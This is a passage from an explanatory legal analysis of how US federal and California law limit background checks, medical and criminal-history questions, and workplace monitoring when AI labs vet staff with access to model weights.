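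The consent requirement gives the candidate limited control, since the FCRA does not stop an employer from rejecting someone who refuses a background report. Her right to a copy of the report is more useful, because she receives it before the final decision and can still point out that it describes someone else. The act sets no waiting period between the copy and the decision, though many employers allow about five business days. It also does not require the employer to change its mind if she is right.

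An adverse action is any employment decision that adversely affects a current or prospective employee. Removing an engineer from the team that handles model weights would probably qualify even if she kept her job and salary, so a lab that did this because of an outside report would have to show her the report first.

### Suspected misconduct

In the late 1990s, an employer that wanted to hire an outside investigator to look into an employee suspected of theft arguably needed that employee's consent. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, said in a prepared statement that a private investigator or law firm that regularly investigated workplace misconduct was generally a consumer reporting agency. Congress changed the rule in 2003. An outside firm's report now does not count as a consumer report if it concerns suspected misconduct relating to employment, is not an investigation of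 the person's credit, and goes only to the employer, its agents, the authorities or others legally entitled to it.

If the employer then acts on the report, it must give the employee a summary of the report's nature and substance, but it need not identify the people the investigators interviewed. OpenAI could therefore have hired a forensics firm in October without alerting the engineer it suspected of planting the recorder. If it had fired him because of the firm's findings, it would have had to give him a summary afterwards.

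The federal exclusion also covers investigations into compliance with the law or with an employer's "preexisting written policies". A lab might try to exploit this by adopting a policy that staff must report foreign business ties, then paying a firm to check everyone's compliance without telling them. The lab could argue that the exclusion covers these checks, but a court could well decide that checking everybody every month is ordinary screening, which it does not cover. The argument is even weaker for applicants, who are not yet subject to the lab's policies. It would also fail in California, where the equivalent exemption requires the employer to suspect the person of wrongdoing.

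### The national security exception

The FCRA has an exception for national security investigations, but only federal agencies and departments can use it. The head of the agency, or a senior official with delegated authority, must find in writing that the report is relevant to the investigation and that giving the person a copy in advance would cause one of several harms, such as flight from prosecution, the destruction of evidence or the compromise of classified information. The investigation must concern someone's access to classified information, or whether such information has been lost or compromised. An investigation concerning unreleased model weights would not qualify on that basis unless the government had classified them.

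The exception suspends the duty to provide a copy of the report before adverse action, but not the duties of disclosure and consent. When the investigation or the need for secrecy ends, the agency must give the person the report with any classified parts removed, notice of any action it took because of the report, and a reasonably specific account of what it was investigating.

### What California adds

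Under federal law, a report is "investigative" only if it draws on interviews. California applies the term to reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, whatever the source, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), an employment law guide. An ordinary report on court records can therefore qualify. California also has a separate act on credit reports, and employers once argued that a single report could not fall under both acts. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Connor v. First Student* (2018), a case about background checks on school bus drivers.

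California Civil Code section 1786.16 requires a separate document that gives the purpose of the report, the agency's name, address and telephone number, and the nature and scope of the investigation. The document must also tell the candidate how to inspect the agency's file and where to read about the agency's privacy practices, including whether it sends personal information abroad. If a lab has ordered a search for links to foreign militaries, a form that mentions only "employment and education history" would be hard to defend.

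In California, the employer must offer a box that the person can tick to receive a copy of the report. If she ticks it, the employer must send her the copy within three business days of receiving the report. Federal law requires a copy only when the employer plans to act against someone, whereas California's rule also covers people it hires. The person can also inspect the agency's file, though the California Civil Code lets the agency withhold certain sources.

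Both statutes limit how far back an outside agency can report, but the federal limits hardly affect frontier labs. The FCRA generally bars agencies from reporting arrests without conviction, lawsuits and most other negative information after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats* notes that the arrest limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more. The act lifts the other limits at the same salary. California has no such exception for well-paid jobs. It also bars agencies from reporting convictions more than seven years after the person's release or parole, which federal law allows. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes an exemption for employers whom a government regulator explicitly requires to check for older records, but a lab's own security policy would not qualify it.

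California's time limit also covers "other adverse information". If a candidate took money from a Chinese talent program for one summer nine years ago, a vendor would probably break the rule by reporting it as a warning sign, though the lab's own staff could still read about it on her CV.

Under California Civil Code section 1786.53, an employer that gathers records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens or unpaid judgments without using an agency must give the person a copy within seven days. The person can waive this right by ticking a box, but the employer must still provide the copy if it then acts against them because of the record. An employer investigating suspected wrongdoing may withhold the record until the investigation ends. Section 1786.55 otherwise leaves existing law on employers' own reference checks and background investigations unchanged.

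An employer that suspects someone of misconduct can order an outside report on that person without advance disclosure, consent or the three-day copy. This exemption requires suspicion of the report's subject, so a lab that knows only that one of 40 people leaked a training plan would have trouble using it to order secret reports on all of them, just as it could not polygraph them all.

The statute, as set out in *2010 California Code* (California Civil Code, 2010), entitles a person to actual damages or $10,000, whichever is more, for a violation, though the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. *Civil Code section 1786.50* (California Civil Code) adds legal fees, and punitive damages if the violation was willful or grossly negligent.

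In January 2026 a state appeals court held in *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific* that people can claim the $10,000 without having suffered any harm. *No Actual Harm Required*, by Maatman, Riley and colleagues, describes how more than 100 tenants had individually sued a Los Angeles landlord over missing disclosures and copies. All had got their apartments, and none complained of an error in a report. If 100 candidates individually sued a lab over a defective form, the lab could owe at least $1 million before legal fees. Under the FCRA, damages for a willful violation are $100 to $1,000 per person unless the person's actual loss is greater, but those damages are available in class actions.

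### A vendor that looks for foreign ties

Strider, which sells intelligence on threats from foreign states, advertises continuous employee vetting to AI companies. It offers to identify high-risk employees, track "risky affiliations, publications, and talent flows", and regularly rescreen people in sensitive roles.

Suppose a vendor gives a lab a score from 1 to 100 for each researcher, based on her co-authors, past employers and links to foreign institutions, and the lab uses the scores to decide who may work with its weights. The score is very likely a consumer report, because the vendor charges a fee, regularly evaluates information about individuals, and supplies the result for decisions about reassignment. The lab would have to give the researcher a disclosure and get her written consent before ordering the score, and give her a copy before removing her access because of it. The vendor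 would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its information as accurate as possible and investigate anything she disputed.

A vendor's contract might forbid customers to use its product for employment decisions, but that would not help much if its salespeople promised employee vetting. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the FCRA, even though its website said it was not a consumer reporting agency.

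A lab could avoid the problem by buying intelligence about organizations instead of people. If a vendor supplies a list of companies and laboratories that work for the Chinese military, and the lab's own staff check candidates' CVs against it, the vendor has not reported on any individual. The lab's use of a match would still have to comply with discrimination law.

### AI scores in court

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets the FCRA, issued guidance that background dossiers and algorithmic scores from outside companies could be consumer reports when employers used them to hire, promote or discipline. The Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute did not change, so it is now up to the courts to decide whether it covers these dossiers and scores.

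The main case so far is *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, which two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed in a California state court in January 2026. Eightfold's software ranks applicants for large employers, including Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects data from social media and other online sources without proper disclosure or consent. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms like "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer has read their applications. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* suggests that the case may be the first to claim that an AI hiring tool broke the FCRA.

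Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates deliberately share or its customers provide. The case is now in federal court, where the company asked the judge in April to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argued that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not cover software that analyzes what applicants submit. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

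Eightfold's argument would be fairly strong for a program that only compared a résumé with a job description. It would be weaker if the plaintiffs can prove that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and reuses it to evaluate them for other jobs and to evaluate other people, as JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* describes. A company that pools information in this way looks more like an agency with files on people than a software supplier.

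The FCRA already covers anyone who "evaluates" information about people to supply reports, whatever technology they use. Congress wrote the definition broadly enough to include a clerk working from paper files. This weakens the argument in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs are stretching decades-old reporting laws to cover a matter courts should leave to legislators.

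The outcome matters to frontier labs mostly when they buy vetting tools. A lab that uses its own model to search the web for a candidate's publications and business interests involves no outside agency. Checks that once required a specialist firm are becoming easier to do in-house, where candidates have the fewest rights to see the results.

### One consent for years of checks

Federal law probably allows a lab to get consent for continuous vetting once, at hiring. The FCRA requires disclosure and consent at some time before the employer obtains a report, and FTC staff have accepted a single form that clearly covers reports throughout employment. The lab would still have to give the employee a copy of the report behind each adverse action.

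California law makes it harder to rely on consent given at hiring, because the disclosure must describe the nature and scope of "the investigation requested". A lab can't easily describe a search that it will order in four years, perhaps from another vendor and with different data. A form that named the vendor and described a fixed monthly search of court records would have a better chance than one that allowed "any checks the company considers necessary". A lab that later changed the vendor or added a search for foreign ties would be wise to get consent again. Anyone who had ticked the box to request a copy would also be entitled to each new report, so a lab that received monthly reports on 1,000 employees might have to send 12,000 copies a year.

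*Assembly Bill No. 1008*, introduced in the California Legislature in 2019, dealt with consent and disclosure for multiple reports. Another version concerned transportation network companies such as Uber, and would have kept the federal disclosure and consent rules for them. Neither changed the law. The text of California Civil Code *§ 1786.16* still dates from 2010. The bill's failure does not prove that a single consent is invalid, but a cautious lab would not rely on one for an employee's whole career.

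### Lyons's case for secret assessments

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage, wants Congress to exempt foreign-influence checks from California's rules. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argues that a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. He proposes giving companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test the government normally applies to companies. He says candidates should not receive counterintelligence assessments. He argues that California's act in effect prevents these assessments by requiring employers to share them, and that Congress can therefore override the act.

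There are good reasons to keep some of an assessment secret, although Lyons does not spell them out. A real agent who received a copy would learn what the investigators had missed, and a former colleague in China who had talked to the investigators could be in danger. But even the government does not insist on permanent secrecy. It gives employees of contractors written reasons when it refuses them a clearance, and its national security exception to the FCRA still requires it to provide a redacted report eventually. Much of what a private vendor finds is already public, such as papers, patents and company registrations.

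Lyons is right that California gives candidates access to outside reports, but overstates the effect by saying this "prevents" the assessment. A lab can still order one if it accepts that the candidate may read it. It can also do the work itself, as long as it shares any court records covered by the public-records rule. If it already suspects an employee of wrongdoing, it can hire an outside firm without telling them. Lyons mentions Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing designs for its AI chips, who openly pitched the technology to investors in China. Google's own staff could have searched for such pitches without telling him, and once they found one, California's exemption for suspected wrongdoing would have allowed an outside investigation.

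In-house work has its own drawbacks. A startup may have nobody who can search Chinese-language records, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can hire investigators to do it. An employer may also be unable to keep its findings secret, because the California Consumer Privacy Act lets applicants and employees ask larger companies, with some exceptions, for the personal information held on them.

Overriding California's act would also fail to achieve the secrecy that Lyons wants, because the FCRA would still require the lab to disclose that it might obtain a report, get the candidate's consent, and give her a copy before rejecting her based on it. A lab would most want to hide an assessment from the candidates it rejects, and federal law already protects them. Congress would have to change the FCRA too, which Lyons does not explicitly propose. Overriding the whole California act would also take rights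 away from tenants and insurance applicants, who have nothing to do with espionage.

In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel propose that Congress override only the relevant procedural requirements of state law, only for defined sensitive AI roles, and leave the other protections alone. They also suggest that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and send the lab a recommendation about access. This would protect sources better than a dossier in the lab's personnel system, but a candidate could lose a job because of a mistake that neither she nor the lab had seen.

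Such mistakes are a serious risk when investigators match names. In 2011 a California car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report from TransUnion, one of the largest reporting agencies, flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class in the resulting Supreme Court case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), included 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A search for researchers with links to the Chinese military could easily repeat the error, since many Chinese scientists have the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. The candidate can often clear this up in minutes by showing that she was at another university when her namesake wrote the flagged paper.

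Congress could protect sources and keep this check by extending current law's approach to misconduct investigations. A lab would give the candidate a summary of the findings without identifying the sources. But she should receive it before the final decision, whereas current law provides the summary only after the employer has acted.

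## Questions about health, money, criminal records and private life

A lab that vets candidates with its own staff avoids most of the duties that come with outside reports, but other laws limit what it may ask. Seven of the 13 adjudicative guidelines concern private life, and the government's questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), asks about most of them in detail. A private employer in California may ask some of the same questions, but it can't ask many of them until it has made a conditional job offer. It can still withdraw the offer if a later check gives it a lawful reason.

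| Guideline | Main law | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological conditions | Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA); California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) | Job-related medical questions after an offer, if everyone entering that job gets them | Questions likely to reveal a disability before an offer; routine medical checks on current staff |
| None (family medical history) | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Almost nothing | Asking at any stage |
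| Drug involvement | ADA; FEHA | Questions about current illegal drug use; drug tests for all applicants | Questions about past cannabis use; questions about past addiction before an offer |
| Alcohol consumption | ADA; FEHA | Asking whether someone drinks; banning alcohol at work | Asking how much someone drinks before an offer |
| Financial considerations | California Labor Code; federal Bankruptcy Code | Credit reports on managers and people with access to trade secrets | Credit reports for most other jobs; firing someone solely for a bankruptcy |
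| Criminal conduct | California's Fair Chance Act; local ordinances | Considering most convictions after an offer, case by case | Considering most arrests without conviction, or sealed records, at any stage |
| Personal conduct | California Labor Code | Questions about past jobs and breaches of confidentiality; reading public posts | Demanding passwords to personal accounts |
| Sexual behavior | Title VII; FEHA | Almost nothing | Questions about marital status or sexual orientation |

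### Mental health

The ADA, passed in 1990, keeps an employer's judgment of a candidate's skills separate from anything it learns about her health. It applies to employers with at least 15 staff, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* describes three stages:

1. **Before an offer,** the employer may not ask disability-related questions or require medical examinations, even if they relate to the job.
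2. **After a conditional offer,** and before the person starts work, it may ask any medical question, as long as it asks everyone entering the same job category.
3. **During employment,** it may ask only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

California is stricter at the second stage, where medical examinations must also be job-related and consistent with business necessity, as Seyfarth notes.

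A question is disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), which took effect that October, gives examples including "Have you ever been hospitalized?" and a question about prescription medications. The SF-86 asks about psychiatric hospitalization and certain diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder, so a lab cannot put that part of the form in its job application. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) also bars employers from asking friends, relatives or former employers anything they could not ask the candidate, so a recruiter may ask a former colleague whether the candidate kept secrets but not whether she seemed depressed.

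The offer also has to be real, which means the employer must first finish any non-medical checks it reasonably can. In *Leonel v. American Airlines* (2005), the airline offered three men jobs as flight attendants and took their blood before it had completed its background checks. It withdrew the offers after the tests led it to discover that they had HIV. The Ninth Circuit let the men sue because the airline had not shown that it needed to test them so early. A California lab should therefore check references and publications, make the offer, look at criminal records, and only then ask about health.

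Suppose a new hire then discloses that she has bipolar disorder, which medication keeps stable. Under California's regulations, the lab may withdraw the offer only if, even with reasonable accommodation, she could not perform the job's essential duties or would endanger her own or others' health or safety. The lab might argue that protecting model weights is an essential duty and that her illness makes her easier to manipulate, but it would need evidence about her in particular beyond the diagnosis. Even the government does not ask about every visit to a therapist. SEAD-4 treats a condition that responds to treatment as less of a concern, and forbids adjudicators to draw a negative inference from counseling alone.

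Once an employee starts work, the lab can ask about her health only if it has objective evidence that a medical condition prevents her from doing the job or makes her dangerous. This rules out an annual mental health questionnaire. The EEOC allows periodic medical examinations only for jobs that affect public safety, such as police officer, firefighter and airline pilot. A lab could argue that jobs giving staff the ability to release a dangerous model also affect public safety, but it is much harder to show that an engineer with depression will leak a model than that a pilot who suddenly falls ill may crash a plane.

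An employer can owe back pay for an improper fitness examination. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, allowed back pay on that basis in a 2025 ruling described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Misapplied Employee Fitness Exam Leads to Back Pay Under ADA*.

A lab must keep any medical information it lawfully obtains in a separate, confidential file. For example, it may tell a supervisor that an employee needs a different schedule, but it may not add her diagnosis to the system where its insider-risk team collects security alerts.

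### Personality tests

An insider-risk team may want to use a personality test to find resentful or unstable people without asking about their health. The leading case on these tests is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Three brothers worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rented out furniture and appliances. The company required anyone who wanted a promotion to take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which measured traits such as depression, paranoia and mania. One question was whether the person commonly heard voices without knowing where they came from. The company refused to promote anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across all the tests.

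Rent-A-Center argued that it had scored the MMPI only for personality traits and that no psychologist had interpreted the results. The court still held that the MMPI was a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and lose a promotion as a result. The company had not argued that the test was job-related and necessary, so the court did not decide whether an employer that could show this could give the test to current staff.

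*The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post on the website of the law review MTTLR, describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over personality tests. The split matters little in California, where state law expressly forbids psychological examinations before an offer. The state's regulations also cover software-administered games and puzzles if they are likely to reveal a disability. Under the EEOC's guidance, a test that measures only honesty, tastes or habits is not medical, so the honesty questionnaires that polygraph law allows are usually lawful under the ADA too.

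### Family medical history and DNA

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars employers from asking about genetic tests and family medical history, even after a job offer. A lab may not ask a researcher whether her mother had schizophrenia, and it must tell any doctor who examines new hires on its behalf not to ask either. The exceptions are narrow. For example, an employer does not break the act if a manager overhears an employee talking about a parent's illness.

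GINA can also limit how an employer investigates an incident. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015), a company asked two employees for cheek swabs to compare their DNA with feces that someone kept leaving in its warehouse. Neither matched. A federal judge held that the company had violated the act, even though the comparison revealed nothing about their health, and a jury awarded the two employees about $2.2 million before statutory caps. If OpenAI had found DNA on the recorder in its conference room, it could have given the sample to the FBI but could not have asked its own engineer for a swab.

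### Drugs and alcohol

Neither federal nor California disability law protects people who currently use illegal drugs, so a lab may ask about current use at any stage. Questions about past use need more care, because past addiction can be a disability. Under the EEOC's guidance, an employer may ask an applicant when he last used illegal drugs, but not how often he used them or whether he has had treatment.

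Under EEOC guidance, an employer may ask an applicant whether he drinks or has ever been arrested for drunk driving, but not how much he drinks. Alcohol tests are medical examinations, so an employer can't require one before making a job offer. A California lab that asks about drunk-driving arrests could still break state law, which generally forbids questions about arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

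California has protected off-duty cannabis use since January 2024. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination in Employment* (2024), an employer generally may not ask applicants about past use or penalize anyone for using cannabis away from work. It may require a drug test, but it may not reject someone because the test finds non-psychoactive traces, which show only that the person used cannabis in the past. The employer may be able to act if a valid test finds psychoactive THC.

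These protections do not apply to positions that involve a federal background investigation or security clearance. OpenAI could ask applicants for its senior investigator job, which requires a clearance, about cannabis use, but it could not ask applicants for an ordinary research job. The SF-86 covers seven years of drug use, so a lab that copies its question for other jobs has to exclude cannabis.

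Drug testing current staff carries more legal risk than testing applicants. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific* (1990), a railroad fired Barbara Luck, a computer programmer, for refusing a random urine test. A California jury awarded her about $485,000, and an appeals court upheld the award. San Francisco has an ordinance that forbids random and company-wide drug tests of employees, so a lab there generally needs a specific reason to think someone is impaired at work before testing them.

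### Debts, credit reports and bankruptcy

Clearance investigators check people's finances because a person in debt may be easier to bribe and unexplained wealth may be a sign that someone has already been bribed. But screening staff for debt, like mass polygraph testing, will mostly flag innocent people.

California forbids employers to use credit reports unless the job falls into one of eight categories, most of which Counsel Stack and vLex's *California Imposes New Background Check Requirements On California Employers* describes. They include managerial jobs and jobs with access to trade secrets or other confidential information. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the managerial category covers only employees under the executive exemption in the state's wage rules. That exemption generally requires them to run a department or team and supervise at least two people, so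 a highly paid researcher who supervises nobody does not qualify as managerial.

An employee who can copy model weights would almost certainly qualify under the trade-secret exception. The exception covers information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that the employer makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A lab could not use the exception for a receptionist who can access only the staff calendar.

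The lab must give her written notice before it orders the report. The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) requires the notice to identify the specific exception, name the source of the report and include a box she can tick to receive a copy. The exceptions also apply to current staff, so a lab can run the regular financial checks that Evanoff recommends for people with access to weights, as long as it follows the rules on outside reports.

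The Labor Code's restriction covers reports but not direct questions, so a lab may ask a candidate about unpaid taxes or gambling debts. It may also ask about gambling addiction, because compulsive gambling is not a disability under federal or California law. But if the lab asks candidates to explain each large debt before it makes an offer, someone may have to reveal cancer treatment. The lab could avoid this by telling candidates to leave out medical debts. California also restricts questions about what applicants earned in earlier jobs, as CalChamber's *Applications for Employment* notes, which makes it harder for the lab to judge whether someone's wealth is unexplained.

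The federal Bankruptcy Code bars private employers from firing employees, or discriminating against them, solely because of a bankruptcy. A separate provision bars government employers from denying someone a job on that ground, but the one for private employers does not mention hiring. At least three federal appeals courts have concluded that private employers may reject applicants because of a bankruptcy. None of those courts covers California. If courts there agree, a lab could reject an applicant because of a bankruptcy, even though it could not fire an employee solely for that reason. Revoking an employee's access to model weights solely because of a bankruptcy could also be unlawful discrimination.

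### Criminal records

California employers with at least five staff have much less freedom than a clearance adjudicator to consider past offenses. Under the state's Fair Chance Act and the regulations of the California Civil Rights Council, an employer that wants to use a criminal record must follow these steps:

1. **Wait.** It makes a conditional offer before it asks about criminal history or searches for it, including on the internet. It may not advertise that applicants "Must Have Clean Record".
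2. **Assess the individual.** It considers how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. It may reject the person only if the conviction has a direct and adverse relationship with the duties of the job.
3. **Give preliminary notice.** It identifies the conviction in writing, supplies any report it relied on and explains the right to respond.
4. **Allow a response.** The person has at least five business days to respond, and at least five more if she disputes the record and is gathering evidence.
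5. **Reconsider.** It takes into account what she sends, such as proof of a mistake or evidence of rehabilitation.
6. **Give final notice.** If it still withdraws the offer, it tells her in writing and explains that she can complain to the Civil Rights Department.

Even after making an offer, employers may not ask about or consider convictions that a court has sealed or dismissed, minor marijuana possession convictions at least two years old, juvenile cases, or participation in diversion programs that let people avoid a conviction. The same applies to arrests that did not lead to a conviction, unless the person is awaiting trial. If the former OpenAI engineer applied to another lab while out on bail, that lab could ask about his pending charge after a conditional offer. If a jury acquitted him, the lab could no longer consider the arrest.

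Federal law is less strict about arrests. According to ACC Docket, the EEOC considers the use of arrest records unjustified but lets an employer ask about an arrest and consider the conduct behind it. California forbids employers from asking about an arrest, but its rule does not prevent them from acting on their own evidence of misconduct, such as OpenAI's camera footage.

The ban on early internet searches is easy to break by accident. A recruiter who looks up a candidate's papers may find a news story about her fraud conviction. The lab is not allowed to consider the conviction before making an offer. If it rejects her before then for some other reason, it may have trouble proving that the conviction played no part. Searching only academic databases before the offer would be safer.

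Local law may add limits. San Francisco's Fair Chance Ordinance generally forbids employers to consider convictions more than seven years old. California regulations presume only that a blanket policy of rejecting people for convictions that old is unjustified, and employers can try to prove otherwise.

### Conduct outside work and online

California has no general law that protects everything an employee lawfully does in her free time. The Labor Code lets the state's Labor Commissioner take up claims from workers punished for lawful conduct outside working hours, but an appeals court held in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003) that this provision created no new rights. The plaintiff was a manager who lost his job for dating a subordinate. A lab may therefore refuse to employ someone who gossips about his employer at parties, though political activity has separate protection.

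Since 2013, the Labor Code has barred employers from asking for usernames or passwords to personal social media, making someone open an account in front of them, or asking for its contents. An employer may ask an employee for posts or messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct or a breach of the law. It may also ask for the password to a work laptop. Even security clearance investigators may not demand passwords to personal accounts, and they can review only public posts.

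A lab may read a candidate's public posts, but it could learn the candidate's religion, disability or sexual orientation from them and might later have to show that this did not affect its decision. It could have someone outside the hiring team review the posts and pass on only relevant findings, such as a post that revealed a former employer's secrets.

Clearance vetting also covers sexual behavior and relationships, partly because of the risk of blackmail. California employers may not ask applicants about marital status, pregnancy or birth control. They may ask whether a spouse already works for the company and, if they need it to check work records, whether the applicant has used other names. Title VII and the FEHA both forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation. A lab should also avoid general questions such as "Is there anything in your life that could be used to blackmail you?",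 because some candidates would disclose an abortion, an HIV diagnosis or a same-sex relationship that they have hidden from their parents.

### A questionnaire for the 40 people who can copy model weights

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel also propose that labs adapt SEAD-4 for their most sensitive staff, including the few people who could move raw model weights, and back it with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. They discuss state law mainly as an obstacle to outside reports. But even a lab that wrote its own questions and hired no vendor would have to delete or postpone much of the SF-86.

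Suppose 30 people at a San Francisco lab have a role that lets them copy its weights, and ten more are applying for it, some from outside and some from other teams. For medical questions, the internal candidates count as applicants, according to CalChamber's *Medical Examinations and Inquiries When the Employee Is an Applicant*, and the 30 count as employees. For criminal records, California's regulations treat the 30 as applicants too if the lab reviews them after a change of policy.

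| Question | Ten candidates, before an offer | Ten candidates, after a conditional offer | Thirty people with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past jobs, dismissals and breaches of confidentiality | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Outside jobs and business interests | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Date of birth and graduation dates | Wait | Ask if needed to check records | Use existing records |
| Height, weight and photograph | Drop | Drop | Drop |
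| Current and former spouses | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Psychiatric diagnoses and hospitalization | Wait | Ask all ten, if the lab can show a job-related need | Drop, unless there is objective evidence about that person |
| Illegal drugs other than cannabis | Ask about current use and when last used | Same | Ask about current use |
| Past cannabis use | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| How much the person drinks | Wait | Ask all ten, if the lab can show a job-related need | Drop, unless there is objective evidence about that person |
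| Non-medical debts and unpaid taxes | Ask; credit report allowed | Same | Same |
| Convictions | Wait | Ask, then follow the Fair Chance steps | Same |
| Arrests without conviction | Drop | Drop, unless a trial is pending | Same |
| Personal social media accounts | Drop | Drop | Drop, except in a misconduct investigation |

Some of the questions the lab should drop look harmless. The SF-86 records height and weight to identify people, but San José State University's *Pre Employment Inquiry Guidelines* lists questions about them as unacceptable, along with requests for a photograph. California generally forbids employers to ask for graduation dates before hiring because they reveal a candidate's age. The lab can usually ask a candidate which degree she has without asking what year she earned it. After the offer, it may need her date of birth to search court records, and should use it only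 for that.

The SF-86 also asks about civil lawsuits. The lab could ask whether a former employer had ever sued the candidate over confidential information. If it asked about every lawsuit, it would learn which candidates had sued an employer for discrimination, and rejecting them for that could be illegal retaliation. Questions about relatives abroad and foreign contacts raise the issue of national origin discrimination.

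Suppose one of the 30 discloses a four-year-old conviction for embezzling from an employer. The conviction is relevant because her job would let her copy something worth billions of dollars. The lab still has to send her a preliminary notice and wait for her reply before it removes her from the role. She might show that she has since repaid the money and handled confidential material for three years without a problem. The lab could decide the risk is still too high, or let her keep her job but require a colleague to approve any copying. If the conviction were nine years old, San Francisco's ordinance would generally prevent the lab from considering it.

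Another of the 30 writes, without being asked, that he takes medication for anxiety. The lab is not allowed to pass this on to the insider-risk team or use it as a reason to review his access. If his manager then reports that he has twice left a server unlocked, the lab can respond as it would with anyone else.

The California Consumer Privacy Act also requires an employer to tell people, when or before it collects their personal information, which categories it collects and how it will use them, according to CalChamber. If the lab repeats the questionnaire every year, it should leave out the health questions and ask about changes, such as new outside work or new convictions.

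A lab can also find out about pressure on its staff without asking about their private lives. It could require all 40 to report any attempt to pay or threaten them for confidential information, and any outside job offer that comes with a request for it. This would apply whatever the nationality of the person making the attempt or offer. An employee threatened with exposure of an affair would have to report the threat but not the affair.

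## Monitoring staff at work and the speech it may not target

A lab cannot count on staff to report every approach from a foreign government, so it also monitors its own systems. Morgan Lewis' *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026) advises employers to review network logs, browser activity, cloud storage and shared drives for signs that someone is taking data out. A private employer in California may do nearly all of this on its own equipment. It has much less freedom to record conversations or access personal devices, and it may not use what it learns to punish people for organizing, political activity or lawful whistleblowing.

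| Distinction | Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| When the employer reads a message | After delivery, on its own server | While the message is in transit |
| Whose device or account it is | A company laptop or work account | A personal phone or private email account |
| What a camera records | Silent video | Sound |
| What staff know | They agreed to this kind of monitoring | They got only a vague notice, or none |

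If a company gives notice that it may inspect its laptops, an employee cannot reasonably expect privacy on them. Wiretap law generally requires consent, not only notice, to intercept communications, but a court may infer consent if the person keeps using the monitored system after clear notice.

### Reading messages

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a phone call, an electronic message or a private spoken conversation. Intercepting means acquiring the contents with a device, so logging only that an engineer emailed a journalist at 9:14 does not count. Victims can also sue for statutory damages of $10,000 or more. The engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI faces a charge under this act, which also applies to the company's own security team.

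The federal Wiretap Act lets an employer intercept a message if one party to it has consented, unless the employer's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A company that provides the communication system may also intercept messages in the normal course of business when this is necessary to run the service or protect its rights or property. This provider exception plausibly covers an automatic scan of outgoing email for model weights. It is a weaker basis for reading everyone's messages without a specific reason, so a careful employer also gets consent.

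An employee's consent to monitoring covers only what the employee agreed to. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a sales company had told staff that it would monitor sales calls but would listen to personal calls only long enough to identify them as personal. A supervisor allegedly kept listening while Carmie Watkins talked with a friend about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that she had not consented to that. Similarly, a lab that tells staff it scans messages for malware does not thereby have their consent to read those messages to find out who is looking for another job.

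Most workplace monitoring avoids the Wiretap Act because the employer reads messages after they arrive. The Ninth Circuit drew this distinction in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002). Robert Konop, a pilot, ran a password-protected website on which he criticized the airline and his union. A vice president logged in under the names of two other pilots, with their permission. The court held that viewing stored pages was not interception, because interception has to happen during transmission. But it let Konop sue under the Stored Communications Act, which forbids unauthorized access to a communications service to obtain stored messages. The two pilots may never have used the site themselves, in which case they could not authorize the vice president's access.

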